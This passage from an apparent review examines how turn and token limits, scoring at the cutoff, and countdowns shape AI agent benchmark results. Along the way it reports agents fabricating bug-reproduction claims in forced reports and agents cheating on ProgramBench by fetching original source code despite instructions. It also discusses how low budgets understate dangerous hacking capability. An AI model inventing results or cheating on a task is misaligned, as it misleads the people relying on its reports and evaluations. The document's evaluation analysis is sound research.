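Extra turns also help most at low limits when the agent's job is to grade other agents. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to inspect files, databases and documents and decide whether another agent had done its task properly. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge, the F1 score, which falls when the judge misses successes or accepts failures, rose with the turn limit, mostly at the lowest limits. Extra turns helped more with judging Word and PowerPoint files than with the other tasks.

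Sometimes the limit has no effect on the score, as with the 40-turn limit in the clinical security evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed at most 9 turns and GPT-4.1 at most 28, and both got a perfect score in all 18 of their runs. Assuming the agents behaved the same way, any limit of 28 turns or more would have produced the same result. With a limit of 9, Claude would still have had a perfect score in every run, but GPT-4.1 would have missed one in at least one run.

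The same limit did matter for GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models. It succeeded in 11 of its 18 runs, but one of those successes took all 40 turns, so a limit of 39 would have reduced the total to ten. In another run, it used 39 turns and then submitted a result with an arithmetic mistake. More turns would have helped there only if the model had used them to check its arithmetic.

### When longer work makes the result worse

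Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmark Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* that extra budget can also hurt performance. Their General AgentBench, which is separate from AgentBench, combines search, coding, reasoning and tool-use tasks. The agent sees the tools for all four areas at once and has to work out which ones it needs.

To make agents work longer, Li and colleagues had the harness add another round of feedback whenever an agent tried to finish. The feedback encouraged the agent to reflect on its work and look for other solutions. They tested five models this way and measured accuracy as the conversations grew to as many as 196,000 tokens.

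Most models showed little or no consistent improvement with more rounds. Exceptions included Qwen3-235B on search and DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning. Accuracy mostly fluctuated within a narrow range on reasoning tasks, while on coding tasks it rose at first, then fell and didn't recover. In a sample of ten reasoning tasks, the agents mostly kept solving the ones they could already solve and kept failing the others, though some answers switched back and forth between right and wrong.

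Li and colleagues call the point where the gains end the "context ceiling". On search tasks it came at about 112,000 tokens for Qwen3-235B and about 96,000 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They argue that the accumulated history eventually overwhelms the model. But the tool descriptions alone take up close to 64,000 tokens, so these models reached the ceiling after only about 30,000 to 50,000 tokens of actual work. With a shorter list of tools, the same agents might have kept improving for more rounds.

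Li and colleagues tested a different change from AISI, so their results don't necessarily contradict AISI's finding of strong gains in coding with budgets of millions of tokens. AISI raised the limit at which the harness stops an agent, while Li and colleagues made agents continue past the point where they would have finished. An agent that has the right answer in round 12 still succeeds under a higher limit, because it can submit immediately. If the harness makes it continue, it may change that answer to a wrong one.

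Li and colleagues' method breaks the formula's assumption that the agent behaves the same way at every budget, so the score can fall. AISI's method could not have shown such a fall, because its published curves count the tasks solved by the time an agent has used a given number of tokens, and this cumulative count can only rise or stay level. AISI also tested some newer models than Li and colleagues, whose models were from 2025, and it found that newer models made better use of large budgets.

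Too much thinking can lower accuracy even without tools. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two mid-sized reasoning models between 500 and 16,000 tokens to solve problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then declined. There were 60 problems, so each answer was worth 1.7 percentage points, and a small decline would be weak evidence on its own.

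Raising a benchmark's round limit shouldn't lower scores for this reason as long as agents can still stop early. The risk is greater for agents that tend to use all the rounds they are allowed.

### More attempts but still one answer

An agent can also start again from scratch several times instead of working longer. Li and colleagues gave agents up to four independent attempts per task. Going from one attempt to four raised the chance that at least one was right (known as pass@k, for *k* attempts) by about 50% on average. For DeepSeek-V3.2, this chance nearly doubled in coding and reasoning.

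A benchmark that accepts one answer doesn't reward having the right solution somewhere among four. The agent also has to pick it out:

score = P(at least one attempt is right) × P(the agent picks a right one, if there is one).

Picking at random among several attempts gives the same average score as making a single attempt. If 30% of attempts are right, a random choice among four is right 30% of the time, no matter how likely it is that at least one of the four is right. Any gain over a single attempt therefore has to come from the agent's judgement.

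Agents were poor at choosing the best of their own attempts. Li and colleagues had them either judge each attempt separately or compare attempts in pairs, keeping the better one each time. Both methods fell short of what a perfect choice would have achieved, though the gap was smallest in coding. The improvement usually levelled off quickly, and in some cases results got worse as the number of attempts grew. Using GPT-5 as an outside judge didn't solve the problem, since it generally did worse than the models judging their own work.

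In *When Agents Slow Down*, repeated independent attempts gain 400 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, for every tenfold increase in tokens. Once a single long attempt improves more slowly than that, it is better to use the remaining tokens on a new attempt. But the agent gets this gain only if something, such as a test suite, identifies the best attempt.

### When a low limit understates ability

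A low limit understates what an agent can do when its capability curve is still rising at that limit. The number of unfinished episodes gives a simple way to see how serious the problem might be. Let *U*(*B*) be the share of episodes that the limit cuts off. If the agent would otherwise behave the same way, its score without a limit must lie in the range

*S*(*B*) ≤ *S*(∞) ≤ *S*(*B*) + *U*(*B*).

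The lower end of the range assumes that every unfinished episode would have failed, and the upper end assumes that every one would have succeeded. By this measure, removing the decision limit in *Mind2Act World* could add up to 3 points to GPT-6 Astra's score and up to 36 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's.

Ye and colleagues had a language model sort 1,759 runs and found that 35.8% were right, 35.5% were wrong and 28.7% had hit the message limit. Without a limit, the score would therefore be between 35.8%, if none of the unfinished runs succeeded, and 64.5%, if all of them did. The upper end of such a range is usually too high, because an agent that is stuck won't finish however long it runs. About 56% of the unfinished runs were stuck in a loop. If none of those would have succeeded, the top of the range drops to about 48%.

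This uncertainty matters most when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking into a network. To show that a model lacks such a capability, they need to know the most it could do, but a score at a low limit only gives a minimum. In AISI's "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would have recorded zero for every model, including those that could succeed with more tokens.

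A real attacker has no reason to respect the evaluator's limit, and a budget that is expensive today gets cheaper as token prices fall. An attacker may also have less trouble picking the right attempt, because someone who has broken into a computer can usually tell that it worked. This makes repeated attempts worth more in hacking than in Li and colleagues' reasoning tasks. If longer work makes the agent worse, the attacker can stop earlier. The relevant number is therefore the highest score on the curve within a budget that an attacker could afford.

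Evaluators can't raise token budgets forever, so AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still reaches harder tasks when it gets more tokens. It is also trying to forecast results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones. Neither method is finished, and a curve that looks flat can rise again if the next group of tasks needs a much larger budget. Until these methods are ready, a score of zero at a low token limit is poor evidence that a model lacks a capability.

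### The case for a fixed limit

A fixed limit makes more sense as a test of efficiency. Someone who plans to stop a customer service agent after ten rounds wants to know how often it succeeds within ten rounds, which *S*(10) measures. A limit also penalises agents that repeat themselves without making progress, which is fair if the user would be paying for the extra rounds.

Agent X from the first example needs 3/0.6 = 5 rounds per success on average, while Y needs 5/0.8 = 6.25. X is therefore the better choice if a user can recognise a wrong answer and try again. But Y is wrong half as often, which makes it better when wrong answers are harmful or hard to detect.

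This defence works only if the limit matches something scarce. Rounds are scarce when each one requires a question to a customer or a slow laboratory test. They are a poor measure of spending when one model uses ten times as many tokens as another in the same number of rounds. In *Proof of Time*, running all the experiments cost $1,782 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $121 with GPT-5.1, although both models had the same message limits.

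The limit also has to be close to the one users would set. A three-round limit measures efficiency for people who need an answer within three rounds, and there may be few of them. Benchmark designers can avoid guessing users' limits by setting a generous limit, not telling the agent about it, and publishing the round in which each success came. Readers could then calculate the score for their own limit.

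## Warnings, forced answers and unfinished work at the limit

When an agent reaches the round limit without submitting anything, the harness has to decide what to do with the unfinished work. It can score the episode as zero, submit the work as it stands, ask for one last answer without further tool use, or ignore the missing submission and grade the environment as the agent left it. Under the last three rules, some of these episodes pass, and the score becomes

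*S*(*B*) = P(*T* ≤ *B* and the answer is right) + *U*(*B*) × *r*,

where *U*(*B*) is the share of episodes that the limit cuts off and *r* is the share of those that pass anyway. Scoring zero sets *r* to 0. The rule hardly matters when the limit cuts off 1% of episodes, but it can decide the ranking when the limit cuts off half of them.

The harness's options at the limit also depend on the task. If the agent has to change a file or a database, it usually leaves some unfinished work to grade. When the task is to answer a question, the harness may have only the conversation, in which case it can only score zero or ask for an answer. In LifelongAgentBench, for example, an agent that never submits can still pass a task that asks for a change, but not one that asks a question.

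### Scoring zero

*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule. The agent gets a written specification and an empty folder, and has two hours to build a complete piece of software. It submits by writing a marker file. Without that file, the harness never runs the hidden tests, and the agent scores zero however good its software is.

Of the 306 runs, 172 failed. In 121 of these, the agent submitted software that failed at least one hidden test, though 95 of the 121 passed at least 90% of the tests. Another 28 runs hit the two-hour limit, 19 ended without a submission, three hit a token limit while the model was reasoning, and one had its tests interrupted.

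A model can score zero on a task because its solution is wrong or because it never submitted one. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3.8 Max, both running in a harness called OpenCode, each solved 6 of the 17 tasks, but they failed the rest for different reasons. GPT-6 Sol submitted all 17 and failed hidden tests on 11. Qwen3.8 Max submitted only six, all of which passed. It ran out of time on ten others and ended the last one without submitting. Without the time limit, GPT-6 Sol's score would still be 35%, while Qwen3.8 Max's could be anywhere from 35% to 94%. The top of that range is unrealistic, because the ten tasks include one that no tested model solved.

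### Automatic submission

In the official low-cost setting of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real problems in software projects, the agent gets 50 model calls and $2 per attempt. When either runs out, the harness submits the current diff (the agent's changes to the code so far). NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, inspected the harness's source code and found no mention of the budget in any prompt, so the limit is silent.

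Three models were run on all 266 of the benchmark's Python tasks. The last column of the table shows what each model would have scored if unfinished work had counted as a failure.

| Model | Score | Attempts that used all 50 calls | Solves from automatic submission | Score without automatic submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.4% | 17.3% | 24 | 50.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.0% | 48% | at least 10 | at most 52% |
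| GPT-5.2 | 52.3% | 36.5% | 33 | 39.8% |

The two limits for Kimi K2.5 follow from its other figures. It solved 149 tasks, but only about 138 of its attempts ended before the 50th call, so at least ten of the successful attempts must have used all 50 calls.

When they finished on their own, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both passed a little over 60% of the time. After a cutoff, Claude's unfinished code passed about half the time and GPT-5.2's about a third. Scoring unfinished code as zero would have widened Claude's lead from 7 points to more than 10.

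Without automatic submission, the order of the models might also have been different. If Kimi K2.5, too, passed about 62% of the attempts it finished on its own, it would have scored about 32% and dropped from second place to third, behind GPT-5.2. The 62% is only a guess, but Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in half of its attempts, so its score depends heavily on how the test handles those attempts.

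### Asking for a final answer

*BABA-Bench*, the patient advocacy benchmark, stops all work on the case after 150 actions but then lets the agent use its "finish" tool once, which closes the case with a report that links each claim to evidence. The grade is based on the state of the simulated world and the log of actions, so a good report can't make up for a form that the agent never sent. The extra action lets the agent hand over its work properly but probably adds little to its score.

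A forced answer matters more when the result depends on that answer. In NS and colleagues' system, a small model first explores the code and writes a report for a larger model, listing the files that probably need changing. The small model has 40 turns. If it hasn't written the report by then, the system sends one extra message requesting it, which happened in 60 of the 266 tasks.

| | Voluntary reports | Forced reports |
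|---|---|---|
| Relevant files that the report named, on average | 59% | 50% |
| Reports that named every relevant file | 28% | 13% |
| Claims to have reproduced the bug that were true | 22% | 9% |

The forced reports were worse, but they still named half of the relevant files. NS and colleagues point out that tasks which use up all the turns tend to be harder, so the pressure to answer may not have caused the whole difference. The false claims are a bigger concern, because a model that has to produce a report may fill in results it never obtained, and a reader can't easily tell those from real ones. NS and colleagues therefore reran every claimed reproduction and deleted the false ones before the larger model saw the report.

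Forced answers also reward guessing. In the forecasting tests by Ye and colleagues, 28.7% of the runs hit the message limit. If every question had four options and the agent had guessed at random in each of those runs, the score would have risen by about 7 points without any improvement in forecasting.

When a question is hard to guess, asking for a final answer at the round limit can give the agent credit for work it has already done. In LifelongAgentBench's Error Case 4, the agent found the right rows with its first query, then kept rewriting the query until it ran out of rounds. It would probably have passed if it had been asked for a final answer.

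### Grading what the agent left behind

The remaining option is to grade the environment whether or not the agent has submitted. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, use this rule in their RepoReuse benchmark. An agent gets five related programming tasks in a row, all in the same code repository. (Ma and colleagues call each task a "turn", but it can include up to 120 commands, so it is closer to an episode.) When the agent stops, for whatever reason, the harness looks for a file in the required place and runs the hidden tests on it. If there is no file, the agent fails all the tests.

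The next task then starts from whatever the agent left in the repository, even if the last task failed. The repository's state therefore affects later work whether or not the agent declared the task finished, so it is a natural thing to grade.

An invented example shows how this choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose a quick agent submits in 90% of its episodes, and a cautious agent, which keeps testing its code, submits in 10%. Half of each agent's submissions are right. In episodes cut off by the limit, the quick agent's code works 20% of the time and the cautious agent's 60%.

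| Invented agent | Only submitted work counts | Stopped repository graded |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 45% | 47% |
| Cautious | 5% | 59% |

The quick agent leads by 40 points under the first rule and trails by 12 under the second. The cautious agent had working code in more than half of the tasks, but someone who saw only the first column would conclude that it can hardly write software.

Such a reversal is most likely when the limit is tight, because more episodes end without a submission. A limit of 30 turns would be tight for SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Pro. Five of the best agents on the Verified leaderboard took between 41 and 58 turns on a typical task (Gao and Peng, 2026, *More with Less*).

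### What counts as the unfinished work

To grade unfinished work, the harness has to define what counts as the work. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a paper on when coding agents should stop, compares two definitions. The main one is the diff between the original code and the agent's current code. The alternative is the patch the agent submitted, or the diff if it submitted none.

Switching to the alternative lowered one agent's success rate by 3.4, 6.1 and 3.7 points on three sets of runs, and raised it by 2.6 points on a fourth. A second agent, which had extra training and seldom wrote a patch file, scored the same either way on the set where the first lost 3.7 points. Even this small choice can therefore change the gap between two agents' scores. The diff in this paper was also incomplete, because it left out edits that the agent had "staged", meaning marked for its next saved version.

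When the cutoff comes matters too, because software often stops working while someone is changing it. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a run whose code passed 747 tests after two and a half hours. The final version didn't build, so it scored zero. *Termination Lag* (2026), which measures how long agents continue after their code is correct, cites work by Kim and colleagues in which agents wrote a correct fix and then lost it through later edits. A harness that grades only the last state gives these agents no credit for the earlier version.

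Saving the code after every step and scoring the best version would avoid this, but it would be too generous, because the agent had no way to know which version would do best on the hidden tests.

A less obvious problem is that many coding tasks come from public projects, so a working solution may already be online. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs. In a side experiment, they gave four models open internet access and told them in the prompt not to cheat. A panel of language models still flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of the tasks for three of the four, mostly because the agent had looked up the original source code.

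Zero2Repo tries to prevent this by blocking code-hosting sites and installation of the original software. After the agent submits, the harness also scans its work for the original package. This scan doesn't run if the agent never submits, so an evaluator grading unfinished work has to run it separately. Ma and colleagues also delete the repository's history before the agent starts, because it would show later changes to the code, which are another source of answers.

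### Whether submitting is part of the job

One argument for failing an agent that doesn't submit is that the user has nothing to use by the deadline. Another is that submitting shows that the agent considers the work ready. If the harness freezes a repository in the middle of an edit, the user doesn't have that assurance and has to find out whether the code works.

The SWE-bench Pro results give this argument some support. GPT-5.2's code was right a little over 60% of the time when the model finished on its own, but only a third of the time when the harness cut it off. Someone without the hidden tests would therefore have good reason to trust the finished code more. The difference was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, so an unfinished diff from one model can deserve far more trust than one from another.

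Some missing submissions are unrelated to the limit. In Zero2Repo, 19 runs ended before time ran out without a marker file. The instructions explain how to submit, so these failures are hard to attribute to the benchmark.

The argument is much weaker when the agent isn't told the limit. An agent can't plan to submit by its 50th call if it doesn't know that call is its last. A zero then shows that the agent's usual way of working takes too long. It doesn't measure whether the agent can meet a deadline, which is the skill the rule is supposed to reward.

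The case for counting unfinished work is that someone can often continue it. A programmer might complete a half-finished repair in a few minutes. Another agent can also take over. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes a system that saves copies of the whole machine during a run. If the run fails, the system restores a promising copy and gives it to a new agent with no memory of the first attempt. The paper tests whether this works better than spending the same budget on starting over.

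But grading the stopped repository as pass or fail captures only part of this value. It gives full credit to an agent that had finished the repair but hadn't submitted it, and none to an agent that was one line short of finishing it. In Zero2Repo, where one submission failed just one of 388 tests, most unfinished work would probably score zero under either rule.

The better rule depends on what happens to the work afterwards. If a system uses the agent's output automatically and only after a submission, as with a payment or a message to a customer, unsubmitted work is worth nothing and should score zero. If a person will look at the repository anyway, as many programmers do, grading the state the agent left it in comes closer to measuring what that person would get. Evaluators can grade the same runs both ways and publish both scores. The difference is the number of points the agent lost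 by not submitting.

### What the agent knows about the limit

Agents get very different amounts of information about their limits, depending on the benchmark. SWE-bench Pro's low-cost setting gives them none. LifelongAgentBench gives the limit once, at the start. BABA-Bench gives the limit and, after every action, updates the number of actions remaining and a file of everything the agent has found so far.

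Ma and colleagues noticed that agents tended to use up the whole budget exploring the code and then submit nothing. They therefore added a counter to mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness in which the agent works only through the command line. Each reply from the environment now includes the number of commands used so far. State grading couldn't have solved this problem, because an agent that only explores doesn't leave a file to grade.

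What to tell the agent also depends on the rule at the limit. If missing the deadline means a zero, an agent that knows the limit should save its last round for submitting. If the harness submits automatically, the agent can use its last round for work, as long as it keeps the code working. An agent that knows the number of rounds but not the rule has to guess, and submitting early is the safer guess.

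### Testing limits with a countdown

Gao and Peng ran one of the few direct tests of different turn limits. They gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. The first had no turn limit, and the agent worked until it declared itself done.

| Model | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task | Turns: 25th percentile | Turns: median | Turns: 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
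| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | $585 | $7.80 | 44 | 52 | 63.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | $408 | $6.47 | 19 | 28.5 | 44.5 |
| GPT 4.1 | 62% | $322 | $5.19 | 38.75 | 49.5 | 66.25 |

In the second arrangement, each model had a fixed turn limit at the 25th, 50th or 75th percentile of its own results in the first. After every action, the agent received a reminder of how many turns it had left.

The 75th percentile worked best. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, depending on the model, and the share of solved tasks hardly changed. The largest saving, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would cut its bill from $408 to about $130. The model's solve rate also rose "by over 3%". With 100 tasks and a starting score of 63%, this may mean only two more solved tasks, which could easily be chance.

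A limit that affects only the longest quarter of runs can save two thirds of the money because a run's cost grows faster than its number of turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro also averaged about 61,000 input tokens per turn, against 33,000 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and its price per token doubled once a prompt went above 200,000 tokens. A few very long runs probably accounted for much of its total cost.

At the tighter limit set by the 25th percentile, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 lost performance gradually, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's performance collapsed. Gemini's limit was about 19 turns, less than half of what the other two had. The same percentile can therefore set a much tighter limit for one model than for another.

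### Separating the countdown from the limit

Gao and Peng suggest that a moderate sense of urgency made Gemini 2.5 Pro more efficient. This is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it, because every run with a fixed limit also had the reminder. To show that the reminder helped, they would need a third group of runs with the same limit and no reminder.

The unlimited runs partly show what a silent limit would have done. A limit at the 75th percentile would have cut off about 25 of each model's 100 runs. Claude 4 Sonnet failed 25 tasks even without a limit. If those were also its 25 longest runs, a silent limit would have saved money without losing any solved tasks. If its 25 longest runs all succeeded, the limit would have lowered its score by 25 points. The real loss must lie between 0 and 25 points, so a small change in the solve rate doesn't show that the agents worked differently.

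The tightest limit, at the 25th percentile, is more informative. If the models had not been able to see the limit, only about a quarter of the unlimited runs would have finished within it. Gao and Peng describe the results of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT 4.1 at this limit as "graceful degradation", an unlikely description of a fall to 25% or less, so the two models probably worked faster when they could see the countdown.

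Retries could explain some of this, however. The harness gave each agent up to three attempts to produce a patch and stopped at the first patch, whether or not it was correct. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of finishing in time, the chance that at least one of three finished would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. The true figure would be lower because attempts at the same task aren't independent: a long task tends to be long every time. Still, an agent with three attempts of up to 44 turns each is more likely to produce a patch than an agent with only one.

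### Limits that can grow

In Gao and Peng's third arrangement, the agent starts with a low turn limit and gets one extension if it runs out. For Claude 4 Sonnet, an extension from the 25th percentile to the median means 44 turns, then about eight more. The harness announces the extension only when the agent has used up the first limit. This arrangement reduced costs by another 12% to 24% compared with fixed limits, and the agents solved about as many tasks or slightly more.

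Gao and Peng attribute the saving to better allocation, since a high fixed limit gives easy tasks more turns than they need. But unused turns cost nothing, and an agent with a limit of 64 turns can submit after 30. A high limit therefore wastes money on an easy task only if the agent keeps working because it has turns left.

The extension experiment is therefore better evidence about countdowns than the fixed limits are. An agent whose limit starts at the median and is later raised to the 75th percentile can take as many turns as an agent that has the higher limit from the start. The main difference is the number on the countdown before the extension. If the first agent costs less and solves as many tasks, the most likely explanation is that a smaller number on the countdown makes agents finish sooner.

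Gao and Peng's harness grants the extension automatically. Ramp Labs, the research group of a financial software company, instead let a coding agent decide whether to increase its own token budget. The agent chose to continue 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented continuing and stopping as equal options.

The agent gave coherent reasons for each decision, but Ramp Labs found that those reasons followed the wording of the prompt more closely than the state of the code. An 18-point change from a few words suggests that agents are poor judges of whether more budget is worth having. It also means that scores on a benchmark with optional extensions would partly depend on how the prompt describes them.

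### Agents that finish too early

A countdown can also make an agent stop too early. This might explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's collapse at 19 turns, if the agent rushed and submitted bad patches. But it may instead have kept to its usual pace and produced no patch. Many runs without a patch would mean that the agent ignored the countdown, while many wrong patches would suggest that it hurried.

Agents also stop early when they have plenty of budget left. *ProgramBench* allowed 1,000 steps and six hours per task, but GPT 5.4 used only 16 model calls on average. In 39.5% of its runs, it never changed a file after creating it. No tested model fully solved any of the 200 tasks. If an evaluator had announced a limit of 20 calls and seen GPT 5.4 stop after 16, they might wrongly have blamed the announcement. To show that a warning caused an early finish, the evaluator needs to run the same agent on the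 same tasks without the warning.

Agents submitted voluntarily in 98.1% of ProgramBench's 1,800 runs, and Yang, Lieret and colleagues conclude that the limits didn't hold the models back. That is fair for most of the models, but 29 of the 34 runs that ran out of time were by Claude Opus 4.6. Those 29 were nearly 15% of that model's runs, so an overall average can hide a limit that strongly affects one model.

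### Why a shortened run is not a run with a deadline

Evaluators often want to know how an agent would have scored with a lower limit. If the agent isn't told about the limit, they can get a six-round score from a fifty-round run, because the agent would have received the same messages up to round six.

When the limit is announced, the agent's first prompt gives it six rounds instead of fifty, and a countdown changes every later message. The agent may then skip background reading, try a likely fix immediately, or submit an answer it would otherwise have checked. The first six rounds of the fifty-round run contain none of these choices. *Done, But Still Working* makes the same point about coding agents, that a recorded run can't replace a new one if the change would affect what the agent does next.

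The error can go in either direction. Suppose an agent normally takes four rounds on half of a benchmark's tasks and eight on the other half, and is right 80% of the time when it finishes. Cutting its long runs at round six and scoring unfinished work as zero gives it a score of 40%.

Now suppose the harness announces the six-round limit. The agent still gets 80% of the short tasks right, and it answers the long ones from incomplete evidence, getting 30% of them right. Its score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, so the shortened runs, which score 40%, understate its performance under an announced limit by 15 points. But if the warning also makes the agent rush the short tasks and get only 40% of them right, its score is 35%, and the shortened runs overstate its performance by 5 points.

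Grading the unfinished code from a long run doesn't solve this, because that code reflects a longer plan. An agent that expects fifty rounds may have taken the code apart by round six to rebuild it later, which an agent that expects only six rounds would be less likely to do.

An evaluator who wants scores for several announced limits therefore needs separate runs for each one. If each round adds the same number of tokens, new runs of five and ten rounds together use only about 5% as many input tokens as one run of fifty.

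## Gathering information when rounds are few

Exploration means using rounds to learn about the environment before answering. An agent explores when it lists a table's columns, asks a simulated patient about symptoms, or tries a search to see what comes back. The grade depends only on how the episode ends, so a search that finds nothing uses up one round but carries no other penalty.

This is true only of actions that leave the environment unchanged. In LifelongAgentBench, for example, a mistaken update alters the table that the harness later grades.

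### How much a few replies can reveal

Suppose the environment can give *b* different replies in each round. An agent that follows a fixed strategy always starts with the same query, because it hasn't seen anything yet. After one round it can be in *b* different situations, after two rounds in *b*², and after *r* rounds in *b*^*r*. Its answer depends only on the replies, so it can give at most *b*^*r* different answers. If there are *N* equally likely cases and each needs a different answer, then

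P(right) ≤ *b*^*r* / *N*.

Three yes-or-no questions can separate at most eight cases, compared with 2^20 = 1,048,576 for twenty. An agent that has three such questions to find the culprit among 100 equally likely suspects will therefore be right at most 8% of the time, however well it reasons. Choosing questions at random doesn't raise this limit, because a random strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

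Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,048,576 cases only if each question splits the remaining cases in half. An even split gives one bit of information, while a question with a 10% chance of a "yes" gives about 0.47 bits on average. Twenty questions of that kind give enough information to distinguish roughly 670 cases.

The round limit matters most in guessing puzzles. In a lateral thinking puzzle, the player reconstructs a hidden story from replies of "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", so each detail takes at least one question. Most of AgentBench's puzzle episodes ran out of rounds.

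The limit on rounds hardly matters in SQL, because one query can return all the data the agent needs if the table is small enough. The practical limit is how much the model can read, as in Error Case 7, where one command produced four million characters. An agent that fails a three-round SQL task has therefore usually asked for the wrong data, misread the reply or broken the protocol.

### Looking before querying

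The Olympic medals question shows what a round of exploration is worth. Under LifelongAgentBench's rules, the agent knows the column names but not the contents. The table might list the country as "United States", as "USA", or as both in different rows. A careful agent would spend its three rounds like this:

1. List the spellings: `SELECT DISTINCT country FROM olympic_medals`
2. Add up the medals: `SELECT SUM(total) FROM olympic_medals WHERE country = 'USA'`
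3. Submit the total.

A hastier agent guesses the spelling and starts with the second query. Suppose its guess covers all the right rows 70% of the time. Of the wrong guesses, 30% match only some of the rows, so the query returns a plausible total that is too low. The rest match no rows. Suppose also that the rest of the agent's SQL is right 90% of the time.

| Plan | Queries needed | Chance of passing |
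|---|---|---|
| Guess, then answer | 1 | 63% |
| Guess; if nothing comes back, guess again (right half the time) | 1 or 2 | 72% |
| Guess; if nothing comes back, list the spellings and query again | 1 or 3 | 82% |
| List the spellings, query, then answer | 2 | 90% |

Looking first is the best plan here, and it works even if the answer uses up the third round. Guessing first does worse because the agent can't tell when a guess has matched only part of the data. If every wrong guess returned nothing, the third plan would also pass 90% of the time and would usually need only one query. With a limit of one query, the agent would have to guess, unless the table were small enough to fetch whole and add up by hand.

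The maximum also depends on how many statements the agent can send per round. If it can send *m* at once, the maximum rises from *b*^*r* to *b*^(*mr*). It could then ask all twenty yes-or-no questions in one message by numbering the cases in binary and asking about each digit. This doesn't help with the medals question in the same way, because the agent has to read the spellings before it can choose among them.

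A single SQL statement can do some dependent lookups, such as finding a customer's number and using it to fetch that customer's orders. But a SQL comparison won't match "USA" to "United States", so the agent has to see the values and react. A limit of three long scripts mainly restricts how often the agent can react, while a limit of three single statements also restricts how much it can look up.

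### Choosing the best option from noisy replies

A laboratory test, unlike a database query, may give a different result each time. When results are noisy, the agent also has to decide how many times to repeat a measurement. The standard mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, which has *K* options, called arms. Each arm *i* gives a random reward with an unknown average μ_i.

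Most work on bandits tries to maximise the total reward collected along the way. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, studied a version that is closer to these benchmarks. The player gets *n* trials and then names one arm, *J*, and only that choice counts. Its quality is the simple regret,

*r*_*n* = μ* − μ_*J*,

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm. Cumulative regret instead adds up the losses from all *n* trials. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, cumulative regret matters because each wrong choice harms a patient. A company testing face creams mostly cares about the one it ends up selling.

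Bubeck and colleagues proved that the better a strategy's guarantee on cumulative regret, the worse its simple regret can be. A player who avoids arms that look bad collects too little data to find out that one of them is good. With standard reward-seeking algorithms, simple regret falls at best like a power of the number of trials, *n*, while trying all arms equally often makes it fall exponentially. But when *n* is small or moderate, the reward-seeking algorithms can still do better.

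A pass-or-fail grade corresponds to a stricter measure, the probability of naming any arm except the best. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, designed an algorithm for this called Successive Rejects. It divides the trials into *K* − 1 phases. In each phase it tries every remaining arm equally often, and then it drops the arm with the lowest average. The last arm left is the answer. By the end of phase *k*, each remaining arm has had

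The number of trials is *n*_*k* = (*n* − *K*) / (*L*(*K* + 1 − *k*)), rounded up, where *L* = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*K*.

With five arms and 100 trials, the algorithm drops one arm after trying it 11 times, another after 14 and a third after 18. It tries the last two 27 times each, which brings the total to 97.

The algorithm drops the best arm in phase *k* only if that arm's average falls to or below the average of one of the *k* worst arms. A standard inequality limits the chance of this for each pair of arms to exp(−*n*_*k*Δ²), where Δ is the gap between their true averages. Adding up these chances gives the error bound

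P(error) ≤ *K*(*K* − 1)/2 × exp(−(*n* − *K*) / (*L* × *H*₂)).

*H*₂ measures how hard the problem is. It is the largest value of *i*/Δ_i² over all arms, where Δ_i is the gap between the best arm and the *i*-th best. For *i* = 1, Δ_i is the smallest gap between the best arm and any other.

Suppose one arm succeeds 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The gaps are 0.2, so *H*₂ = 5/0.04 = 125. For 100 trials, the bound on the error probability is 6.5, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound falls below 5% only after almost 1,200 trials. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theory guarantees little with only a few dozen trials.

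*Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (Carpentier and Locatelli, 2016) proved that no strategy can improve on this type of bound for every problem, except by constant factors, but improvements on particular problems remain possible. *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026) reports substantial gains with limited trials on many problems, though not all.

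Bandit problems are only a loose analogy for language agents. A language agent has to think of its own queries instead of choosing from a fixed list. It can also often guess that a column named "country" contains country names, whereas a bandit algorithm starts with no knowledge of the arms. Repeating a database query adds no information, unlike pulling the same arm again. Bandit theory is most useful for tasks with noisy measurements and a known set of options, and a task with three rounds of SQL queries has neither.

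### How language models explore

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind of bandit problem. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each had five buttons to choose from. One paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the prompt, for example by hinting that the model should explore, summarising past results or asking it to reason step by step.

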